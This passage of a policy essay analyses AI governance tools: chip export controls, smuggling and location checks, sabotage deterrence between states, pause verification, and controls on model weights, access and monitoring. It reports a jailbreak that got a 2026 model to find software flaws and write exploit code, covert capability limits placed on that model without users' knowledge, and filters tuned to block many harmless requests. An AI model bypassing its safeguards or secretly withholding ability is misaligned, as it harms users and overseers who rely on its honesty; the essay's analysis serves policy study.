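Some arithmetic shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose, in an invented example, that a small group with a good model wants to damage a power plant. It has a 90% chance of finding a flaw, 50% of making it work, 50% of gaining access, 10% of staying hidden long enough, 2% of understanding the machinery and 20% of holding its organisation together. If these chances are independent, the chance of success is

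0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.00009

or nine in 100,000. An analyst who looked only at the 90% would overrate the group 10,000-fold. A model that found a flaw every time would raise the result only to ten in 100,000, whereas a model that raised the group's understanding of the machinery from 2% to 20% would multiply it by ten. Progress on physical processes therefore deserves closer watching than another record at finding flaws.

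The same group might want a ransom instead. It would not have to hide for months or understand any machinery, so its chance against one company would be 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 4.5%. If it attacked 100 companies, it could expect to succeed against four or five.

Ransom attacks can also cause physical disruption without the hard parts of a cyber operation. In May 2021 a criminal gang locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The gang never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol for days. An analyst therefore has to work out which parts a particular harm needs before deciding which of them is scarce.

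## When chips are the scarce input: chip controls and agreements between states

When an actor is short of compute, a government can withhold chips, agree on limits with other governments, or threaten to disrupt a rival's project. These tools fit three kinds of capability. The clearest is training a frontier model, which occupies tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks or months. The second is running millions of copies of a model at once, which also takes more chips than anyone can easily hide. The third is any capability that depends on a lead over rivals, such as staying hidden in a network whose defenders have good models of their own. A state that wants such a capability has to keep adding compute for as long as its rivals do.

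Chip controls do little about fraud, propaganda or simple cyber crime. Most of the campaigns that Puri reconstructed could have run on a single older chip, and running one copy of the largest open-weight models takes about 13 modern chips. A customs service looking for shipments of thousands of chips is unlikely to detect such small quantities.

### Why a few governments can control chips

Unlike a trained model, a chip is a physical object that officials can find, count and withhold. Very few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply, and Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use.

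Sastry and colleagues describe three ways governments could use this position. A register of chips would show officials who can train a large model. Licences would let them decide who gets the chips. Limits built into the hardware, such as a cap on how fast chips exchange data, could stop a buyer from linking thousands of them for one training run. They also warn that such powers could threaten privacy and concentrate control. They want governments to leave small-scale computing alone and to review the list of controlled products regularly, because a chip that is rare today may be common in five years.

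### The supercomputer precedent

From 1949 to 1994 the United States, its European allies and Japan ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal group that kept a common list of goods, including fast computers, that its members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Some companies in member countries evaded the controls. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg secretly sold the Soviet Union machinery that could make quieter submarine propellers.

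After CoCom dissolved, the United States kept its own limit on the speed of computers that its companies could sell without a licence to buyers in countries such as China and Russia. In 1996 the limit, in millions of theoretical operations per second, was 2,000 for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. Officials raised it to 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, so the civilian limit doubled about every 15 months. In 1999 Apple's new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough to fall under the controls, and Apple advertised it surrounded by tanks.

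In *Building on the Basics* (1995), Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart proposed a test for limits of this kind. A workable limit must be above the performance of computers too common to control and below the performance that some important military use requires. Once computers that common are fast enough for every important military use, no such limit exists.

The test gives different answers for the two kinds of AI capability. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a threshold capability, so common hardware is eventually enough. The compute needed for a lead-dependent capability rises with the frontier, so a limit can work as long as officials keep raising it.

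### American controls in December 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide on terms that varied by country. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

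In between, the administration loosened restrictions on chip sales to China. Officials had presumed that they would refuse licences for certain powerful chips. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, limit a product's shipments to China and Macau to half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. Buyers must also screen their users to keep anyone without permission from using the chips remotely.

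China then added limits of its own. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that Beijing was approving imports of Nvidia's H200 chip one case at a time. The technology companies ByteDance and Tencent each had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China, while Chinese-made chips took over the Chinese market. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's family, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026). It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, and *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) noted that the company had left such sales out of its forecast. A seller's government can withhold chips only from a buyer that still wants them, and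 Beijing had apparently decided that its own chip industry mattered more than buying Nvidia's chips.

Chinese companies could also rent access abroad to chips they could not buy. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that chip sales to a firm headquartered in China need a licence wherever its offices are, but this applied only to sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain one. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers unusually likely to pass chips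 on, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). American companies operating there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

The rule sets "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The chip behind the earlier cost estimates performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit equals about 760 such chips. At 15% to 35% of peak speed, 760 chips would need 60 to 140 years to repeat Grok 4's training run, and one to three years to reach the 10²⁵ operations at which the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk. They could also hold nearly 60 copies of a trillion-parameter model. The rule therefore blocks frontier training but still lets a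 customer adapt a model or run it on a modest scale.

The rule has gaps. The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, so a company could rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected places. The rule also exempts training for software that recommends products or posts, which an inspector may struggle to tell from other training. A separate rule would extend restrictions on blacklisted firms to their affiliates, but the administration has suspended it until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

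### Smuggling and location checks

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had complied with the controls. It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Senators from both parties pressed him about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). CyberScoop put those deals at $12 billion and said some of the chips may have gone to China.

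The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. If each chip takes about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million chips. Prosecutors have caught far fewer. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or half a percent of that total. The estimate comes from one firm, but it would have to be many times too high for the prosecuted cases to be most of the trade.

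Location checks are the main proposal for closing this gap. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after t seconds puts the chip within a distance of

c × t ÷ 2

where c is 300,000 kilometres a second. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer in less than 30 milliseconds. The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require controlled chips to have some form of location check.

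Barnett wants the location check to be always on, so that a chip works only if its location is verified, because smugglers will switch off an optional check. But even a check that nobody can switch off shows only where a chip is. It doesn't show who is using a computer in Malaysia over the internet, which is why the United States also needed the remote access rule.

### What the controls have achieved

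Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity but too few chips. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. This is the strongest public evidence that the controls are limiting China's computing capacity, although it compares only two sites and leaves out Nvidia chips that are in China, legally or otherwise.

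However, Chinese developers can already do some of their work on Chinese chips. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handle a substantial share of live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). But answering users' questions is easier than frontier training, because operators can divide the requests among many separate groups of chips, while training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly.

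Chinese models have also stayed closer to the frontier than these hardware figures suggest. By the waiting-time calculation, a developer with 7% of the leader's compute would trail by 11 months to 2.4 years, depending on how fast algorithms improve, but the British and American institutes measured lags of four to eight months. Distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips could all account for the difference. No government has imposed a watertight control, so the measured lags cannot show what one would do.

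In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn expect Chinese firms to reproduce in time the technology that export controls deny them, partly because the controls make it profitable to develop substitutes. On this view, the controls delay those firms, and their value depends on how governments use the delay. Horowitz and Kahn add that if open-weight models a little behind the best are good enough for most business, crime and military work, states will have less reason to stockpile controlled chips.

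Delaying a rival matters more for lead-dependent capabilities than for threshold capabilities. For a threshold capability, a two-year delay gives defenders two years to prepare, and the advantage ends once the rival reaches the threshold. For a lead-dependent capability, a rival that is always two years behind may never get the benefit. At the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues estimate, a state two years behind has less than a hundredth of the frontier's effective compute, however fast it is improving. This holds only if the controls keep working every year, and the main threat to that is the substitutes that Horowitz and Kahn expect.

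### How better methods wear away a compute limit

Barnett considers a much stricter chip-based control, in which governments agree to ban training runs above a set amount of compute. States would move all sizeable groups of chips into data centres monitored by inspectors, and would track new chips from the factory. Existing models could keep running. He lists 15 developments that could make such a ban fail, and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse.

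Better algorithms, one of the five, let a developer train a dangerous model with less than the permitted compute, so governments would have to lower the limit. They would then have to monitor smaller data centres, which are more numerous and easier to hide. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train such a model, controlling compute would no longer work. Barnett therefore thinks a pause lasting more than a few months would also have to restrict research into better algorithms. Such restrictions would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and hard to verify, because researchers can move and a government may not let foreigners inspect a secret programme.

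Distributed training, in which several small sites train one model together, also weakens chip limits, including the American rule's allowance of about 760 chips for each unconnected site. Companies and smaller groups continue to publish methods for it. Barnett suggests restricting the total memory of chips in unmonitored sites, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces, though he admits that a skilled opponent could disguise that traffic.

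Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, the limit on training no longer helps. Running the model takes only a few of the chips that training required, and a developer could not prove that it had deleted every copy even if it had. This is Barnett's case for acting early. His forecast of catastrophe is open to dispute, but the case for acting early holds for any capability that takes many chips to create and few to use.

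Several of his recommendations would cost little now. Governments could keep chipmaking machines out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspection, and could encourage small customers to rent computing instead of buying chips, which would keep the hardware in a few large places that officials can watch. The new American rule treats renting as a loophole, but the two positions are compatible if data centres check their customers' identities, as the rule requires.

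### Mutual sabotage

Chip controls imposed by one group of countries cannot restrain a state that makes its own chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose deterrence for that case in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no major power would let a rival gain a decisive lead in AI, or lose control of a system in the attempt, without trying to stop it. Any such project would therefore attract sabotage, which should discourage states from starting one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

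The sabotage could escalate in steps:

- spying on a developer's staff and internal messages
- covert interference, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often
- open cyber attacks on a data centre or its power plant
- physical attacks on the buildings
- attacks on many sites, or threats against things unrelated to AI

A state could not easily protect its data centres from sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make the steps of escalation known in advance, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

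They compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, but Iran replaced the centrifuges it lost, and a corrupted training run might likewise delay a developer by some months. The threat also requires each side to know what the other is doing. Nuclear powers could count missile silos from satellites, but a satellite image of a data centre cannot show whether it is training a new kind of system or answering customers' questions. A government that misjudged this might attack a commercial service. The threat also works best while frontier projects are large enough to find, and better algorithms and distributed training may make them harder to find.

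Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect deterrence to restrain terrorists and small rogue states, so they also propose nonproliferation. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, guard model weights, and require companies to detect malicious customers. Tracking chips is well suited to stopping a pariah state from building a large computing centre, but stopping a terrorist group that needs only a handful of chips would depend mostly on the other two measures.

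### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Horowitz and Kahn object to the comparison with uranium. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get, and they think AI has no such input. They also argue that AI, unlike nuclear technology, is useful in almost every industry, and that its military value rises gradually with its quality, while even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. They would build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, instead of creating an "IAEA for AI" modeled on the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

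Their objection is strongest against a single regime for all AI. It goes too far for frontier training alone, because the gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 suggests that chips do exclude some buyers for now. Smuggling does not settle the matter either, since the nuclear regime also leaked and nine states have the bomb. Their third point is right about some uses of AI, which do improve gradually, but a threshold capability is more like a weapon that an actor either has or lacks. The two harms that prompt the nuclear comparison, help with biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, depend largely on threshold capabilities, and small actors may need few chips for them.

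### Verifying a pause

Although neither side trusted the other, American and Soviet leaders agreed to intrusive inspections under the START treaties, which cut their nuclear arsenals. Barnett offers this as evidence that a verified limit on AI training is possible. Inspectors could use satellite images, electricity records and sales records to look for hidden chips before asking to enter a building. Military data centres would be the hardest to inspect, because a state may refuse entry even if it has nothing to hide.

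Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long such an agreement could last. The model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower's capability F_B grows by two routes, its own research and ideas that spread from the leader, whose capability is F:

growth of F_B = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

Here δ is the share of the gap that the spread of ideas closes each month. At the start, the spread of ideas supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap shrinks, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month lag.

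Those 12 months are also the time the leader has to notice cheating and respond. Both sides keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheated two years into the pause would have more chips and could catch up in 5.74 months. The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, and at some point monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. In Gan's example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the response time falls below 6.89 months.

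| Change to the example | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both sides do safety research and can verify it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It fails from the start |

Rivals with similar amounts of compute have less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause for the United States and China, which is longer than any case in the table.

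Gan presents the figures as an illustration, and they depend on assumed payoffs. The model also leaves out what a country gives up by letting rivals inspect its secret sites, which could rule out an agreement sooner. But the direction of the result does not depend on the exact numbers. If the response time shortens because chip stocks grow, an agreement that also limited new chips would last longer than one that only stopped training. New chips are also easier to track than those already sold, because the supply chain is concentrated.

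### Narrower agreements

The United States and China may find it easier to cooperate against other people. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by Americans and Chinese who take part in an unofficial dialogue between the two countries. Kyle Chan proposes three measures:

- common rules on what models may help with in cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, so that a criminal refused by one country's models cannot simply turn to the other's
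- shared information about people who try to misuse models
- an emergency line for crises, such as an attack by a private group that makes it look as if the other government is responsible

Qi Haotian, from the Chinese side, supports the idea but wants small, separate steps that build trust and do not hold back poorer countries' development.

In the same collection, Michael O'Hanlon warns that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear arms control workable. Sastry and colleagues call compute detectable. Both are right, but at different scales, because inspectors can find a data centre that trains frontier models but not a terrorist cell's laptop or rented server. Agreements aimed at small actors therefore have to rely on shared warnings and on what companies allow their models to do, rather than on counting chips.

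Autonomous weapons raise the same difficulty. After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva on 21 November 2026 gave experts two years to draft international rules. The United States had proposed a slower path to a nonbinding agreement, Russia has also resisted binding rules, and the governments did not settle whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). An inspector could not easily tell whether a drone can attack on its own, because a software update might add or remove that ability. Rules about how armies use such weapons may still help, as the American and Soviet navies' agreement on dangerous manoeuvres did without limiting the number of ships.

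On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, suggested that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They would measure ability by perplexity, which Kaplan of Anthropic criticised as incomplete and easy to game. Only someone with access to the model can measure perplexity, which is a further disadvantage for an agreement between states. A government checking a foreign developer from outside would still have to start with the developer's chips and electricity.

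## When the model is the scarce input: controls on weights and access

A frontier model is the scarce input when an actor has everything else a harm requires and no open-weight model is good enough. An analyst can check this by asking whether the actor could succeed with the best open-weight model, assuming its safeguards have been removed. In mid-2026 the answer was no for attacks on well-protected software. In tests on known Chrome flaws, the leading closed models wrote full attacks and the open-weight Kimi K3 wrote none, so a skilled criminal would have gained a great deal from access to a closed model. A frontier model is probably also the scarce input for trained biologists working outside their speciality, because the best evidence that models help them comes from Anthropic's newest closed models.

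Controls on weights and access are poorly suited to fraud and propaganda, since small open models already do that work. They are also poorly suited to mass surveillance, because a private actor with the best model would still lack the cameras and the police. Where these controls are suitable, they delay access by about as long as open-weight models take to catch up, which British and American evaluators have measured at four to eight months.

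### Encryption and intrusion software

Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have historically been far less successful than controls on physical goods.

In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could sell software abroad only if its keys were short, in practice 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one such key in eight days by trying possible keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Strong encryption was already abroad by then. Phil Zimmermann had released his program PGP in 1991, and copies spread over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. Because the rules did not cover printed books, MIT Press published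 the program's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed version back into a computer.

The controls did slow the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, because companies such as Netscape shipped a weaker version to foreign customers. That probably helped intelligence agencies for some years. But anyone with a particular reason to hide could get PGP, so the weaker encryption mainly affected law-abiding foreigners. The United States dropped most of the limits in 2000, but many web servers kept accepting the old short keys. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit this to read supposedly secure traffic.

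The other case began in December 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export-control group that succeeded CoCom, added "intrusion software" to its list to stop companies selling spyware to repressive governments. The entry covered the systems that create and control such software, and the technology for developing it. Security researchers share that kind of technology when they warn a foreign company about a flaw. When the United States proposed its own version in 2015, so many researchers objected that the government withdrew it and went back to renegotiate the entry. Members exempted flaw reporting and incident response in 2017, and the United States did not issue its rule until 2021.

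The entry gave governments a legal way to refuse some sales. Italy, for example, withdrew the general export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team in 2016. But the trade continued, partly because Israel, which is not a member, licensed exports by NSO Group, and governments used the company's Pegasus spyware against journalists. A control on spyware companies can only be as strict as the government that licenses them. The early burden of the entry fell on people who repair software.

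### The American control on weights

The United States first put model weights on its control list in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly double the compute of the most advanced models of the time, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted models whose weights had already been published by their developers, judging that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the moment. It also exempted closed models less advanced than the best open one. The cutoff for closed models would therefore have risen as open models improved, in line with the check above.

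Few companies wanted to send their most valuable files abroad, so the entry would have burdened them little. The Trump administration abandoned it with the rest of the rule in May 2025, before it could be properly tested.

### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury secretary about this.

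On Friday the 12th, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. This covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow bypass.

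The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, described it as giving users a working cyber weapon (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named models that anyone can test, while the government did not publish its evidence. If Anthropic is right, the capability was already available from other models, so the shutdown did not withhold anything scarce.

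On 26 June the department let a list of American organisations, and their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the rest of the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

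### Whether using a model counts as an export

American export law covers sending a controlled item out of the country. It also covers releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". Transferring a copy of the weights would fit either definition, but a customer of a hosted model receives only its answers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why such an answer is hard to call a release. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself release it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government's best reply is that a rival can rebuild part of a model from its answers, a process called distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though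 a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answer one.

Under a narrower theory, the government could restrict particular answers that a model gives. Export law controls information needed to develop certain weapons and hacking tools, and an essay on the legal site Just Security argues that frontier models can probably produce some of it. To justify restricting two whole models in June under this theory, the government would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

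Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible legal basis but doubts that remote use is clearly an export. He points out that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export law to remote use, which suggests that existing law didn't already cover it. The rule on rented computing that took effect in November avoids the problem because it requires a licence for the chips that go into a data centre, not for customers' remote use.

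An Anthropic customer, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, and the legal question is still open. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to (S&P Global (2026)). He added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at [its] disposal" if they do not cooperate. The legal doubt may therefore matter less than it seems, since a company that depends on the government's goodwill may comply with an order it could defeat in court.

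### Speed, nationality and cost

The government's order withdrew a capability from the whole world in one evening. No chip control can do that, and nobody could have done it to an open-weight model. But the order affected only the copies on Anthropic's servers. The next day, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and change it. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* concedes that such an order can provide "friction and time" but argues that the capability is no longer confined to one place.

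Nationality turned out to be a poor basis for controlling access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for customers, explains that a model may be built into a sales platform or a coding tool that passes requests along automatically. Each customer would have to know the nationality of everyone who uses its software. Even a perfect check would have excluded a Canadian hospital's security team while admitting an American criminal.

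Most of the harm fell on people who had done nothing wrong. Legion told the court that losing access threatened its survival. Rozenshtein warned that the order might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) claim in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the order barred most of the American laboratories' own engineers. That is too strong, because they count foreign-born staff, many of whom were presumably exempt as citizens or permanent residents.

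They also argue that foreign governments learned from the order not to rely on American AI, and that GLM-5.2 was a response to it. Z.AI cannot have trained a model overnight, so the order can have affected only the timing and marketing of GLM-5.2. The claim about foreign governments is more convincing. Chinese open-weight models already handled about 61% of traffic among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and buyers who have seen a product withdrawn on a Friday evening have one more reason to prefer a model they can keep.

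Rasser wants Congress to replace such letters with a review agency and graduated remedies. A narrow bypass would require a repair and monitoring, and a moderate one would lead to restricted access. Only an acute threat would warrant an emergency order, which the agency would have to check within 72 hours and justify in writing within 30 days. He would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has about 30 staff.

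### Protecting weights from theft

A developer that wants to keep a model on its own servers has to protect the weights from theft, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's identity checks and filters. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, lists 38 ways an attacker might steal weights and proposes five levels of security. The lowest would stop amateurs, and the highest is meant to withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues thought no company could reach the highest level without years of work and help from government.

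The large size of model weights makes them harder to steal over a network. If a company limits the traffic leaving its secure network to one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte takes nearly 12 days, which gives staff time to notice. The limit doesn't stop an employee who can carry a drive out of the building.

Good security probably stops criminal groups, and it makes theft expensive for a state. The developer bears nearly all the burden, through slower work for its researchers and spending on salaries. But the protection lasts only until somebody publishes an equally good model. Sharing weights only with approved people is a weak compromise. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. Chinese officials also worry about leaks. Nusca (2026), in *China mulls limiting foreign access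 to advanced AI models*, reports that in July they talked to companies about penalties for leaking or stealing advanced AI technology.

### Checking identity and dividing access into tiers

Under tiered access, a developer gives the public a restricted version of a model and gives vetted users a fuller one. The developer can check a user's organisation and purpose, which are better evidence of intent than a passport. Vetting stops most anonymous users and forces criminals to steal or borrow a real organisation's account. It doesn't stop dishonest employees of approved organisations. The scientists whose accounts Anthropic blocked in September might have been such employees.

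Access restrictions most hurt people who have a good purpose but no institution to vouch for them, such as an independent security researcher or a small company in a poor country. Restrictions also do more damage when users do not know about them. In June, Anthropic withdrew limits it had covertly placed on Fable 5's abilities after AI researchers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). When Fable 5 returned in July, it notified users when it had blocked a request and passed it to an older model.

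Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees a legitimacy problem when decisions about who may use a strategically important technology move from governments to companies, whose commercial interests may not match the public's. The June list of approved organisations shows the opposite risk, that a minister decides by letter who gets access.

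### Monitoring what users do

Monitoring applies to users who already have access. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. For Fable 5, it deliberately set them to block many probably harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past the filter would get answers only to those. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that staff could look for patterns of abuse.

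Harmful requests are so rare that most users a filter blocks will be innocent under almost any setting the developer chooses. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, it would block 99 harmful ones and about 100,000 harmless ones.

Filters are also imperfect. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, though nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June. It is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google so that governments and companies can agree on which bypasses matter. The scale would rate a bypass by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique.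 By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would have scored low on the first criterion.

Monitoring can catch a patient attacker whom an identity check missed, as when Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign. It also makes distillation harder. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing a model's earlier reasoning in a conversation, which was meant to hinder rivals who were extracting that reasoning in bulk (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). But a blocked attacker can switch to an open-weight model the same day, if one is good enough.

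### Limiting the publication of weights

A government could also forbid developers to publish the weights of models above some level of capability. This would keep those models from everyone who wants to use them without safeguards, but only until another developer publishes an equally capable one. If a rival is three months behind and intends to publish, the ban delays access by three months, however long it stays in force.

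The White House has not tried this. Its framework for reviewing frontier models before release is voluntary, and its text excludes any restriction on open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A lobbyist told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. Zhou reports that by mid-October Washington had not banned those models or blacklisted their makers over distillation. A ban on American use would not stop a foreign attacker who has a copy.

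| Instrument | Who is stopped | For how long | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Thieves, though perhaps not the best intelligence services | Until somebody publishes an equal model | The developer |
| Identity checks and tiers | Anonymous users and most small criminals | Until an open model catches up or a vetted account leaks | Honest users who cannot prove their purpose |
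| Monitoring | Users who misuse the hosted model | Until they switch to an open model | Innocent users, in blocked requests and lost privacy |
| Limits on publishing | Everyone who would have downloaded the model | Until a developer in any country publishes an equal one | Researchers, small firms, countries without a developer |

### The case for and against open weights

Open weights let outsiders do things that no hosted service allows. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings, repeat an experiment years later on the same model, and test what happens when someone retrains it. *Thought for the Week*, from the law firm Baker McKenzie, rates open models as generally better for transparency and auditing but more prone to abuse. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company. Defenders can use open models too, as Hugging Face did to fight off an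 intrusion. Once people have downloaded an open model, a letter ordering a shutdown cannot disable their copies.

The objection is that a developer cannot repair or recall copies it has published. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) starts from this loss of control and concludes that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

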